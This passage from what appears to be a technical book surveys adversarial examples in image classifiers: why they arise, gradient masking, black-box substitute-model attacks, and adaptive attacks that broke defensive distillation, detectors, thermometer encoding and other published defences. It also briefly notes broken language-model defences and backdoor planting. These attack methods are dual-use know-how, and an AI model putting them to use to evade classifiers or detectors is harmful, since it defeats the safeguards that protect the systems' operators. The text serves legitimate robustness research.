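An example shows why such a feature can be useful. Suppose a program tells cats from dogs by two independent, normally distributed measurements, outline and texture. Outline averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Texture averages only +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average for cats divided by its variance, which gives outline a weight of 1 and texture a weight of 40. It misclassifies about 1% of animals, compared with 16% for a classifier that uses outline alone. But a typical cat scores $1 \times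 1 + 40 \times 0.1 = 5$, and an attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.15 can lower that score by about 6.2, which makes the program classify the cat as a dog.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this situation and prove that, for a given total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction. Like Tanay and Griffin, they attribute the vulnerability to directions in which the data vary little. In their model, though, those directions help the classifier label data correctly, and more data would only add evidence for using them.

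They then looked for such features in real photographs. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and made small changes to every training image until the network assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, such as "dog" on a plain picture of a cat. They trained a new network from scratch on these relabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

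In one version they chose the new labels at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that every cat might become "deer" and every deer "dog". The fixed rule is the harsher test, because a network that learned what cats look like would call every cat in the test set a deer. They repeated both versions on a reduced ImageNet:

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from the reduced ImageNet |
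|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. To a person, every image the new network was trained on would have looked mislabelled, so whatever it learned about cats must have come from the alterations to the images.

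A companion experiment removed the hidden patterns. Ilyas and colleagues adjusted unrelated photographs until an adversarially trained network represented each one in nearly the same way as a chosen training image. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had substantial accuracy even under adversarial attack. When they made the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the newly trained network had good accuracy on clean images but almost no robustness. The training data therefore affect how vulnerable a network becomes.

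### The published replies

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on this work. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the alterations might contain faint traces of features that people do use. He trained a linear model using only features that he could prove to be robust. On the random-label set it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so visible features may account for a good part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, the result for the reduced ImageNet.) On the fixed-rule set the same method got 6.81%, worse than guessing, so he found no leakage there. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the 63.3%.

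*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), another comment, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even without the alterations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% test accuracy. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a second network trained only on those pictures and labels classified 91% of handwritten digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that the new network partly copies the old one.

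In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted much of this description but denied that it undermines their result. They argued that if the alterations had exploited features that were useless for classifying ordinary photographs, a network that copied those features would have done badly on ordinary photographs too.

Nakkiran (2019) gave the most damaging reply in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He searched for alterations that would fool one network while ten others, trained separately on the same data, still gave the right answer. His attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, about as often as a standard one, but his examples fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for the standard attack. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, using a fixed rule to assign the wrong labels. The network trained on his examples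 got 2.5% of ordinary photographs right, against 23.7% with standard examples. It had learned to match visible content to the wrong names, and gave 75.9% of ordinary photographs the wrong label that the rule prescribed, such as "deer" for a cat. The alterations in its training images had not taught it to recognize real cats.

His figures for the standard attack also qualify the original result. Under a maximum-change budget, the predictions of the network trained on standard examples matched the visible content more often than the hidden patterns (40.4% to 23.7%). Under a Euclidean budget, they matched the hidden patterns more often (33.2% to 27.3%). Whether a network relies more on visible content or hidden patterns evidently depends on the details of the attack.

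Nakkiran also built a task with no hidden patterns to exploit. Each image was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value on this task. Nakkiran trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, and it failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

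Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and a footnote in the original paper confirms this. They had argued that some do, so eliminating overfitting would not eliminate all adversarial examples. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer between networks and that networks learned nothing from training on them, as expected if shared features cause transfer. Both sides' evidence indicates that the examples an attacker can transfer between networks are mostly the ones that exploit real patterns.

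*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether those patterns are useful at all. The relabelled sets contain only patterns that networks trained on labelled photographs had already picked up, so good results on them do not show that the same patterns would help a system trained in another way.

### The size of the region assigned to a class

Goodfellow and colleagues had found that when they showed their deep network 10,000 images of random noise, it gave some digit a probability above one half 98.35% of the time. Salvatore and colleagues proposed that this kind of error explains adversarial examples. They argued that if a network classifies an enormous variety of images as cats, some of them are bound to lie close to any photograph of a dog.

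The researchers define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample the set for a class such as "cat", they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", keeping every pixel value within its permitted range, until the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this from new noise to collect up to a million images.

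They measure how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances of the samples along their $D$ principal directions, the ratio is

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Samples that vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of 20. A second measure estimates dimension from each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. A million samples are too few for this many dimensions, so the second measure gives only a lower bound.

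For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the other measure gave at least 500. Photographs of a single class scored about 10 and 20 on these two measures. On ImageNet, a standard network's participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

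The results were similar for CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of captioned images to match pictures with text. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 for similarity to a vague caption such as "an image of a cat". Salvatore and colleagues found images that looked like static but scored 0.6. The region for a string of gibberish was as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

If large regions make networks fragile, more robust networks should have smaller regions. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each network with attacks that change pixel values by at most 8 steps out of 255. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks, still far above the 10 for photographs. The distance from random noise to the region rose as the ratio fell. Most samples looked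 like static, but the most robust networks produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer for some of the classes with the lowest ratios. Tests on ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

The correlation is striking, but it doesn't establish a cause. Most of the robust networks were made robust by adversarial training, which makes a network's output respond more slowly to changes in the image. That slower response would by itself lengthen the path from noise to a probability of 0.9, so it could explain both the robustness and the smaller region. A threshold of 0.9 is also much stricter for robust networks, which often have only 60 to 70% confidence in ordinary photographs, compared with 95% for standard networks.

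Because a network's outputs change continuously, all these regions strictly have the full 3,072 dimensions. The participation ratio describes how the samples spread within a region and does not measure its volume. A million images of unaltered random noise would have a ratio of about 3,063. The standard network's 3,060 therefore mostly reflects that the search hardly had to change the noise before the network classified it as a cat, which is a serious failing in a classifier.

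To connect size with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues calculated distances in a toy model where the region is a randomly placed ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions inside a space of $D$. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the typical radius. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, they report a fall from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The toy model supports the direction of the effect, but a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, and an attacker who changes every value by 8 steps out of 255 moves the image by only 1.7. The ellipsoid alone would not put an adversarial example within his reach.

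One of the 18 networks is also evidence against the claim that robustness requires low dimension. It had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, yet its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 across the ten classes. A better way to test causation would be to train networks to have smaller regions without showing them any attacks, and then measure whether they became more robust. None of the 18 was trained to have smaller regions.

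### More data and larger models

These explanations can all hold for the same network. A network that adds up thousands of faint but predictive patterns in a nearly linear way would be vulnerable to the sign attack, would share errors with other networks trained on similar data, and would label static as a cat if it contained enough of the patterns that predict cats. Salvatore and colleagues object that hidden features cannot explain why robust networks compress the whole region. But a network that stopped responding to thousands of faint patterns would respond to changes in fewer directions, so the work of Ilyas and colleagues would lead us to expect some compression.

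The two explanations differ on whether more data would help. If overfitting tilts the boundaries, as Tanay and Griffin believed, more and cleaner examples should help, and clean labels are enough for Nakkiran's black and white images. If the hidden patterns are truly predictive, more photographs from the same source will only make networks rely on them more. CIFAR-10 networks have adversarial examples of both sorts, so more data would probably remove some and leave the ones that transfer between models, which are the most useful to an attacker without access to the model.

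Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a large enough network can represent a function that resists small changes, but that ordinary training does not require it to learn one. On their account, there is no particular reason to expect a bigger network made of the same nearly linear parts to be safer. A bigger network might also pick up more of the hidden patterns. The CLIP result is the most direct evidence here that scale alone is not enough, since training on a massive collection of images left its regions about as large as those of an ordinary classifier. Larger models and more data look more promising when combined with adversarial training, which penalises errors under attack. The leading networks on RobustBench combine this training with large numbers of synthetic images.

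## The argument that attack is easier than defence

Researchers would still need a way to get rid of adversarial examples even if they knew exactly why ordinary training produces them. By February 2017 they had proposed several defences, but fooling a model was still much easier than building one that nobody could fool. Goodfellow and Papernot gave three reasons for this in their blog post on whether attack is easier than defence.

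One argument that attack is easier than defence is that a model must give a good output on every possible input, so an attacker needs only one that fails. Another is that defenders have little theory to work with. Finding an adversarial example for a neural network means solving a non-linear, non-convex optimisation problem. Mathematicians can say little in general about the solutions to such problems, so it is hard to argue that a defence rules out a whole set of adversarial examples. The last argument is that the defences of the time did not adapt. A network trained on one-step adversarial examples, which took little computation to make, usually resisted new examples of the same kind, but slower attacks that take many steps usually fooled it. Goodfellow and Papernot compared this to "whack-a-mole", since each defence fixed some vulnerabilities and left others.

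Non-convexity also keeps an attacker from knowing whether he has found the closest adversarial example, but he doesn't need the closest one, because any error within the budget will do. The defender has to choose parameters $W$ that keep the loss low after the attacker has done his worst to every image, a problem that Papernot and colleagues set out in their survey *SoK*:

$$\min_W\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|r_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x_i+r_i,\,W),\,y_i\big)$$

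The attacker works on one of the inner maximisations, for one image, with the parameters fixed, while the defender has to keep estimating all of them as he changes the parameters. If his estimates are too low, he will believe that the model is safer than it is.

### Hiding the gradient

Goodfellow and Papernot used a thought experiment to illustrate the most common way that defences fail. Suppose that a classifier's output for a photograph is 99.9% "airplane" and 0.1% "cat". A slight change to the photograph slightly changes these probabilities, so an attacker can tell which changes make "cat" more likely. If the operator reveals only the winning class, almost every slight change leaves the output at "airplane", and the attacker has no gradient to follow. Hiding the gradient in this way is called gradient masking. It makes the model's errors harder to find, but the model still misclassifies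 every image that it misclassified before.

An attacker can find the hidden errors by attacking a substitute model, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF files. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, added a way for the attacker to generate most of his own training data. He trains the substitute on the target's labels for about a hundred inputs, then makes a new input from each one,

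$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_y(x)\big),$$

where $F_y(x)$ is the substitute's score for the label $y$ that the target gave, and $\lambda$ is the size of the step. These new inputs lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so their labels help to locate the target's boundaries. (When Papernot and colleagues sent random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.) The attacker sends the new inputs to the target, retrains the substitute on the larger set, and repeats. After a few rounds, he makes adversarial examples for the substitute and sends them to the target.

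Papernot and colleagues first attacked a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online service, had trained automatically on MNIST. They built a substitute model, starting with 100 digits they had written on a laptop trackpad. The substitute classified only 67% of test digits correctly, but 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled MetaMind's network. When they started with 150 MNIST test digits instead, 84.24% of the examples fooled it. Similar attacks fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time, after 800 queries each.

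These rates are for large changes to the images, with each pixel allowed to shift by up to 0.3 of its full range. Amazon's model was also a simple weighted-sum classifier, which is particularly easy to fool. The researchers had uploaded the training digits to all three services themselves, so they were not attacking a product that a company had built for its own use. Still, the experiments show that hiding a model's parameters and probabilities is not enough to protect it.

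### How two defences hid the gradient by accident

Defensive distillation was one of the leading defences of the time. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from a method for compressing large networks. A network normally turns its class scores $z_i$ into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

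where $T$, the temperature, is usually 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it to label the training images with probabilities, such as 60% "7" and 40% "1". He trains a second network of the same design on these labels at the same temperature, then sets the temperature back to 1 for use. The hope was that the second network would learn which classes resemble each other and respond more smoothly to changes in the image.

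An attack that could alter up to 112 pixels of a digit succeeded 95.89% of the time against an ordinary MNIST network and 0.45% of the time against a distilled one. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The distilled network's average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for an ordinary network. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues took this as evidence that the network was smooth. They also argued that the method would not start an arms race, because it was not clear how an attacker could exploit knowing about it.

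The gradient vanishes mostly because the temperature is returned to 1 after training. A network that has to be confident when its scores are divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. Suppose the correct class leads a rival by 500 points. During training, the rival gets a probability of about $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. In use, when the scores are no longer divided, it gets about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$, which a computer working at ordinary precision rounds to zero, along with the gradient. But resetting the temperature cannot correct any wrong label, because dividing every score by the same number never changes which score is highest.

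Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, confirmed that the average total size of the scores had grown from 5.8 to 482. They divided the scores by $T$ again before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to the attack. It then succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed about 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels against an ordinary network. They had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it gives no sign that distillation made the network safer. Later that year, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reported new attacks that always succeeded on both distilled and ordinary networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which proposed an improved version of the defence, conceded that the original had masked gradients instead of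 reducing errors.

One-step adversarial training masks gradients in a different way. To save compute, it estimates each inner maximum in the defender's problem as the loss after a single step along the sign of the gradient. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that training can make this estimate small without making the network robust. This can happen when the loss curves so sharply around each training image that the gradient there gives the attack an unhelpful direction.

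They found this happening in large ImageNet networks. One of them misclassified 26.6% of one-step adversarial examples made with its own gradient and 36.3% of those made on a different, undefended network. An attacker with full knowledge of the network therefore did worse than one who had never seen it, which is a telltale sign of masking. The defended network's gradient was larger on average than an ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), although Goodfellow and Papernot had supposed that this kind of training mostly flattens a model. The gradient was a poor guide for an attacker, who could do much better by taking a small random step away from the image before computing it.

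Not all the benefit of adversarial training came from masking, though. Papernot and colleagues had trained MNIST networks with two different budgets and attacked them with one-step examples made either on the defended network itself or on a substitute:

| Budget in training | Budget in attack | Success rate, examples made on the defended network | Success rate, examples made on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
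| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

With the smaller training budget, attacking through the substitute worked better than attacking the network directly, as would be expected if the training had masked the gradient. With the larger one, the substitute attack almost stopped working at a budget of 0.3. Papernot and colleagues concluded that defending against larger changes was more promising than making a model insensitive to tiny ones. All the attacks in this table took a single step, so their low success rates may still overstate how robust the network was.

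### Fields where the defender has the advantage

Goodfellow and Papernot looked for comparisons outside machine learning. They thought the attacker usually has the advantage in physical conflict, since it is much easier to build a nuclear bomb than a city that can withstand one, but that the defender seems to have the advantage in cryptography.

The one-time pad is the simplest example. The sender and receiver share a secret list of random digits, and the sender adds the next one to each digit of the message, dropping any carry. Every possible result is then equally likely, whatever the message was. As long as the list is random, secret and never reused, an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the message's digits, regardless of skill or computing power. Everyday ciphers use short keys, and their security also depends on the unproved assumption that no method of breaking them is much faster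 than trying the keys. A 128-bit key has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values, so a computer that tried a billion per second would need about $10^{22}$ years to try them all.

Their other example was differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about one person from the result of a computation on many people's data. Let $A$ be a procedure that uses some randomness, such as a way of training a model, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

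$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\eta}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S].$$

The number $\eta$ is the privacy budget (usually written $\varepsilon$, like the perturbation budget), and a smaller one means more privacy.

A survey on an embarrassing question shows how this can work. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads he answers truthfully, and on tails he tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says so 75% of the time, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so $e^{\eta}=3$. Seeing one person's answer can at most triple an observer's odds on the true answer, whatever else he knows and whatever method he uses. The limit therefore holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, a guarantee that patching known attacks one at a time can't give.

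In both fields, the defender chooses the randomness he adds, and the proof is about that randomness. Image recognition, by contrast, lacks a precise statement of what to prove. According to Papernot's 2018 review, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, researchers can state the requirement for privacy both intuitively and rigorously, but nobody knows how to state precisely the requirement that a model solve its intended task and only that task.

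The usual substitute, a correct label for every change within a budget, has the right form because it covers attack methods nobody has thought of. But an attacker on an image classifier can easily avoid the guarantee by choosing a change outside the budget, and an eavesdropper has no similar way around the mathematics of a cipher. In 2017, even this limited property had been proved only for small tasks, and Tramèr and colleagues thought strong formal guarantees for ImageNet were out of reach.

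Goodfellow and Papernot also argued that the "no free lunch" theorem does not make defence hopeless. The theorem states that, averaged over all possible datasets, no learning algorithm does better on new inputs than any other. It applies only if we assume nothing about the task, and anyone who studies adversarial examples already assumes that small changes to an image leave the right answer unchanged. *SoK* gives a simpler reason not to give up, which is that an attacker cannot manipulate a classifier that gets every input right. Goodfellow and Papernot left open whether anyone could build a classifier close enough to that ideal.

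### Logic, timing and cost

The argument mixes three separate points, about logic, timing and effort. The logical point is that one failing input refutes a claim about all inputs. This is true of any guarantee, including those that hold, so it does not by itself give attackers the advantage. An attacker needs only one method that breaks a cipher, yet good ciphers remain secure. A sorting program has to be right for every possible list, and programmers can prove that it is.

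*SoK* describes the contest as a game in which the defender publishes a classifier first and the attacker then picks the best way to alter its inputs. Papernot's 2018 review gives another example of the advantage of moving second. An attacker who tampers with training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to some trigger, and the defender can then try to remove it. A company can plant the same kind of response in its own model as a watermark, to identify stolen copies, and a thief can then try to remove it. Removing such a response is often easier than planting one that lasts, which favours the defender in the first case and the thief in the second.

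But cipher designers also move first. They publish their designs, and attackers can study them for decades. Moving second helps an attacker only if the design has a weakness that the attacker has the resources to find.

The real difference between ciphers and classifiers is how much work an attack takes. Trying every key would take $10^{22}$ years, while finding an input that fools an undefended image classifier takes one gradient calculation, or 800 queries if the attacker can't see the model. The main support for the 2017 argument is therefore an experimental result about the models trained by then. A better training method could change that result, so Goodfellow and Papernot were right not to claim more.

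Ordinary software has long had a milder version of the same problem. In their classic 1970s account of security, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder found no complete method for avoiding flaws in general-purpose systems and recommended design principles instead (McMahan, Mironov and colleagues, 2017, *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*).

### What a defender can do outside the model

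The 2017 argument is mostly about a model on its own. A company that runs one as an online service can also limit queries, replace the model, keep its details secret and add checks around it, all of which make an attack harder.

Limiting queries helps least against a patient attacker. The basic method of training a substitute model doubles its queries every round, so ten rounds starting from 100 inputs would take 102,400 queries. Papernot and colleagues cut this to 3,600 by generating new inputs from only a random selection of existing ones after the third round, and the substitutes still matched their targets' answers reasonably well. An attacker could also spread the queries over many accounts. However, more complicated inputs and models require more queries.

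Kilcher and Hofmann (2017), in *The best defense is a good offense*, proposed altering the probabilities that a model returns so that nobody could train a useful substitute on them. They reported that this stopped attacks based on a substitute and did not affect ordinary use. But the attack on MetaMind needed only the winning class, so altering the probabilities would not affect such an attack if the winning class stayed the same.

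Randomness meant to frustrate an attacker's search can make a model more vulnerable to someone who keeps trying, according to *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). A model with fixed behaviour gives the same answer every time it receives a particular input. If a randomised model errs on that input 1% of the time, an attacker who sends it 300 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

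Replacing the model makes the attacker's substitute out of date, but some of the old adversarial examples will probably fool the new model too, because separately trained networks share many of their errors. A service can also refuse to answer when the model has low confidence. Papernot warned that attackers can often manipulate confidence, and that stricter checks turn away more legitimate users. He also suggested sending queries from unknown users to a slower, more robust model, and keeping logs to detect attackers while they are still exploring, though nobody knew how to tell exploratory queries from ordinary ones.

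Relying on secrecy conflicts with one of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, open design, which requires a system to stay secure when its workings are public. A cipher meets this requirement because only its key has to be secret, and its user can quickly change a key that leaks. A company can't change a trained model so easily. Papernot gave two reasons to expect a model's secrets to get out. First, an insider may leak the model, or someone who owns a device that runs it may extract it. Second, anyone who can query the model can build a substitute. A classifier is useful only because its answers are informative, and each answer also reveals a little about where its boundaries are.

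The principle rules out relying on secrecy for a guarantee, but secrecy can still be useful. Papernot himself cited the computer scientist Butler Lampson's view that no real-world system is perfectly secure. On this view, security means making attacks expensive enough to balance the cost of protection against the cost of recovering from a break-in. By that standard, the attacker's advantage is greatest when he can download the model and test it privately as often as he likes, and much smaller against a monitored service where every failed attempt costs him money or risks exposing him.

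### Later versions of the argument

Goodfellow had the same problem with one of his own defences. In December 2017 he presented a way of encoding pixel values that greatly improved accuracy under direct attack on CIFAR-10. His slides, Goodfellow (2017), *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, show only a small improvement against transferred examples, as one would expect if much of the gain came from masking. They also suggest that robust networks are hard to train because training works best when a change to a weight has a large, predictable effect on the output, whereas defence requires a change to the input to have a small or unpredictable one.

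Carlini (2018), in *On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning*, told the story as a running joke in which the lesson learned went from not letting adversaries use gradient descent, to not letting them access the model at all, to "Give up." Papernot was more hopeful that month. He noted that cryptography had made great progress once its researchers formally defined the attacker's goals and abilities, and asked whether machine learning, much of which is also mathematical, could do the same.

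*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) attributes more of the problem to poor testing. It says that progress on defences has been slow, and that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences had been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. This weakens the argument that attack is inherently easier, because if researchers publish defences without testing them properly, many will fail even if good defences are possible.

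Language models have made the argument harder to rebut. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) wrote in *Position* that even the "toy" problem of small, bounded changes remained largely unsolved, and argued that the problems language models pose are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Without a budget $\varepsilon$, a defender can't write down the minimisation problem he wants to solve. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that attackers, some of them human, had fully or substantially broken 12 well-known defences for language models by adapting to each one.

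## Published defences re-tested by stronger attackers

When researchers propose a defence, they report its robust accuracy, which depends on the attacks they tried. Other researchers can check this figure by building an adaptive attack (one made with knowledge of the defence) and comparing the new accuracy with the published one. They keep the original designers' perturbation budget and other rules, because anyone can fool a classifier if allowed to change the image without limit.

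Carlini and Wagner's attack on defensive distillation followed this pattern. Distillation might have been an unusually weak defence, so later studies re-tested several defences at once.

### Ten ways of detecting adversarial examples

By 2017 several groups had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. Even against an attacker who did not know there was a detector, six of the ten did much worse than their designers believed. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

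One of the detectors was a separate network trained to tell ordinary digits from altered ones. It caught 98% of adversarial digits made without regard to it. To fool both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one classifier with eleven classes, the ten digits and "adversarial". If $Z_i(x)$ is the first network's score for digit $i$, and $D(x)$ is the detector's score, which is positive when it suspects an attack, the merged scores are

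$$G_i(x) = Z_i(x) \ \text{ for the ten digits}, \qquad G_{11}(x) = \big(D(x)+1\big)\,\max_j Z_j(x).$$

Suppose the highest digit score is 12. If $D(x)$ is 0.5, the eleventh class scores 18, so the merged classifier chooses it. If $D(x)$ is −0.5, the eleventh class scores only 6, so the merged classifier chooses the digit. When the merged classifier labels an image with the wrong digit, the first network therefore also misclassifies it and the detector doesn't flag it. A standard attack on the merged classifier succeeded every time and changed the images by an average Euclidean distance of 2.31, compared with about 2.05 for an undefended network.

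The form of the loss $G$ matters because the attack uses a fixed constant to balance the size of the change against progress towards the wrong label. If the loss varies by several orders of magnitude during the search, no constant works well. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss often made a detector look much stronger than it was. Designers who test their own defence in good faith can therefore choose a poor loss and publish a robustness figure that is far too high.

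### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested the methods from all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed to resist only black-box attacks. One of the nine methods they tested was proposed as a way to recognise adversarial examples, not as a defence.

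Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that results from the defence's design. Some included a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others altered the image or the network at random, so each gradient calculation applied to only one random draw. And others passed the image through so many successive calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous.

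The attackers had a remedy for each. Where a defence rounded its input, they ran it unchanged to get its output and used a smooth approximation only to compute the gradient. Where a defence applied a random transformation $t$, they averaged the gradient over several draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

For very long calculations, they rewrote the problem in terms of different variables so that the gradient stayed usable.

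Six of the seven fell completely. The table shows five of the nine defences for which the designers' own figures allow a comparison:

| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy after re-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixel values | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding the image | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more probable one | 46% | 9% |
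| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

The designers of the random resizing defence considered a stronger attack that would cover more of the random patterns, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Attackers later made it feasible by averaging over random draws.

Athalye and colleagues only partly broke the seventh defence, Defense-GAN, which redraws each input using a generative network trained to produce images of digits, then classifies the result. They found adversarial examples among the images the generator can produce, which a perfect redrawing would leave unchanged. The actual redrawing was imprecise and often lost the attacker's changes, so their attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

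The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, and their claims held up under re-testing. Madry and colleagues trained one of them on examples made with a many-step attack, which estimates the attacker's best move much better than a one-step attack does. Their network still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel value by about 8 steps out of 255. The other was cascade adversarial training, whose designers had already attacked it strongly themselves and claimed only 16% accuracy.

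### Thermometer encoding, from 80% to 30%

Thermometer encoding is the pixel encoding that Goodfellow presented in December 2017. He and his co-authors wanted to break the near-linearity that he blamed for adversarial examples. With ten levels, the encoding replaces a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 with ten entries:

$$\tau_k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

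Pixel values of 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. As a pixel gets brighter, each digit stays at 0 until it jumps to 1, then stays there. Its slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so an ordinary gradient attack can't use it to work out how to change the pixel.

The designers knew this and built their own attack, which worked on the encoded entries. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8 steps out of 255), the encoding alone gave 50% accuracy under this attack. Adding adversarial training with the same attack raised accuracy to 80%.

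Their results already suggested that the direct attack was too weak. When they tested the encoded network on adversarial examples made on a different network without the encoding, accuracy fell to 67%, lower than under the direct attack. The direct attack must therefore have been missing many errors, as it had with one-step adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding for computing the network's output. For the gradient, they replaced each entry with

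$$\hat\tau_k(x) = \min\big(\max(x - k/10,\ 0),\ 1\big),$$

which has a slope of 1 wherever the pixel value is above the threshold $k/10$ and 0 below it. The resulting gradient is only roughly right, but over many steps it is good enough to find errors.

| CIFAR-10 network, budget 0.031 | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
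| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% when they used the designers' attack, so the designers had measured correctly but with a weak attack. Adversarial training without the encoding had kept 47%. The encoding therefore raised the reported robustness by more than 30 points but lowered robustness against a better attack by 17. The encoded network had trained against the designers' weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

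### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

An obvious response was for designers to test their defences against attacks tailored to them before publishing. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no designers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences to find out whether the newer claims were more reliable. All thirteen were less robust than claimed, and most were no more robust than a baseline model.

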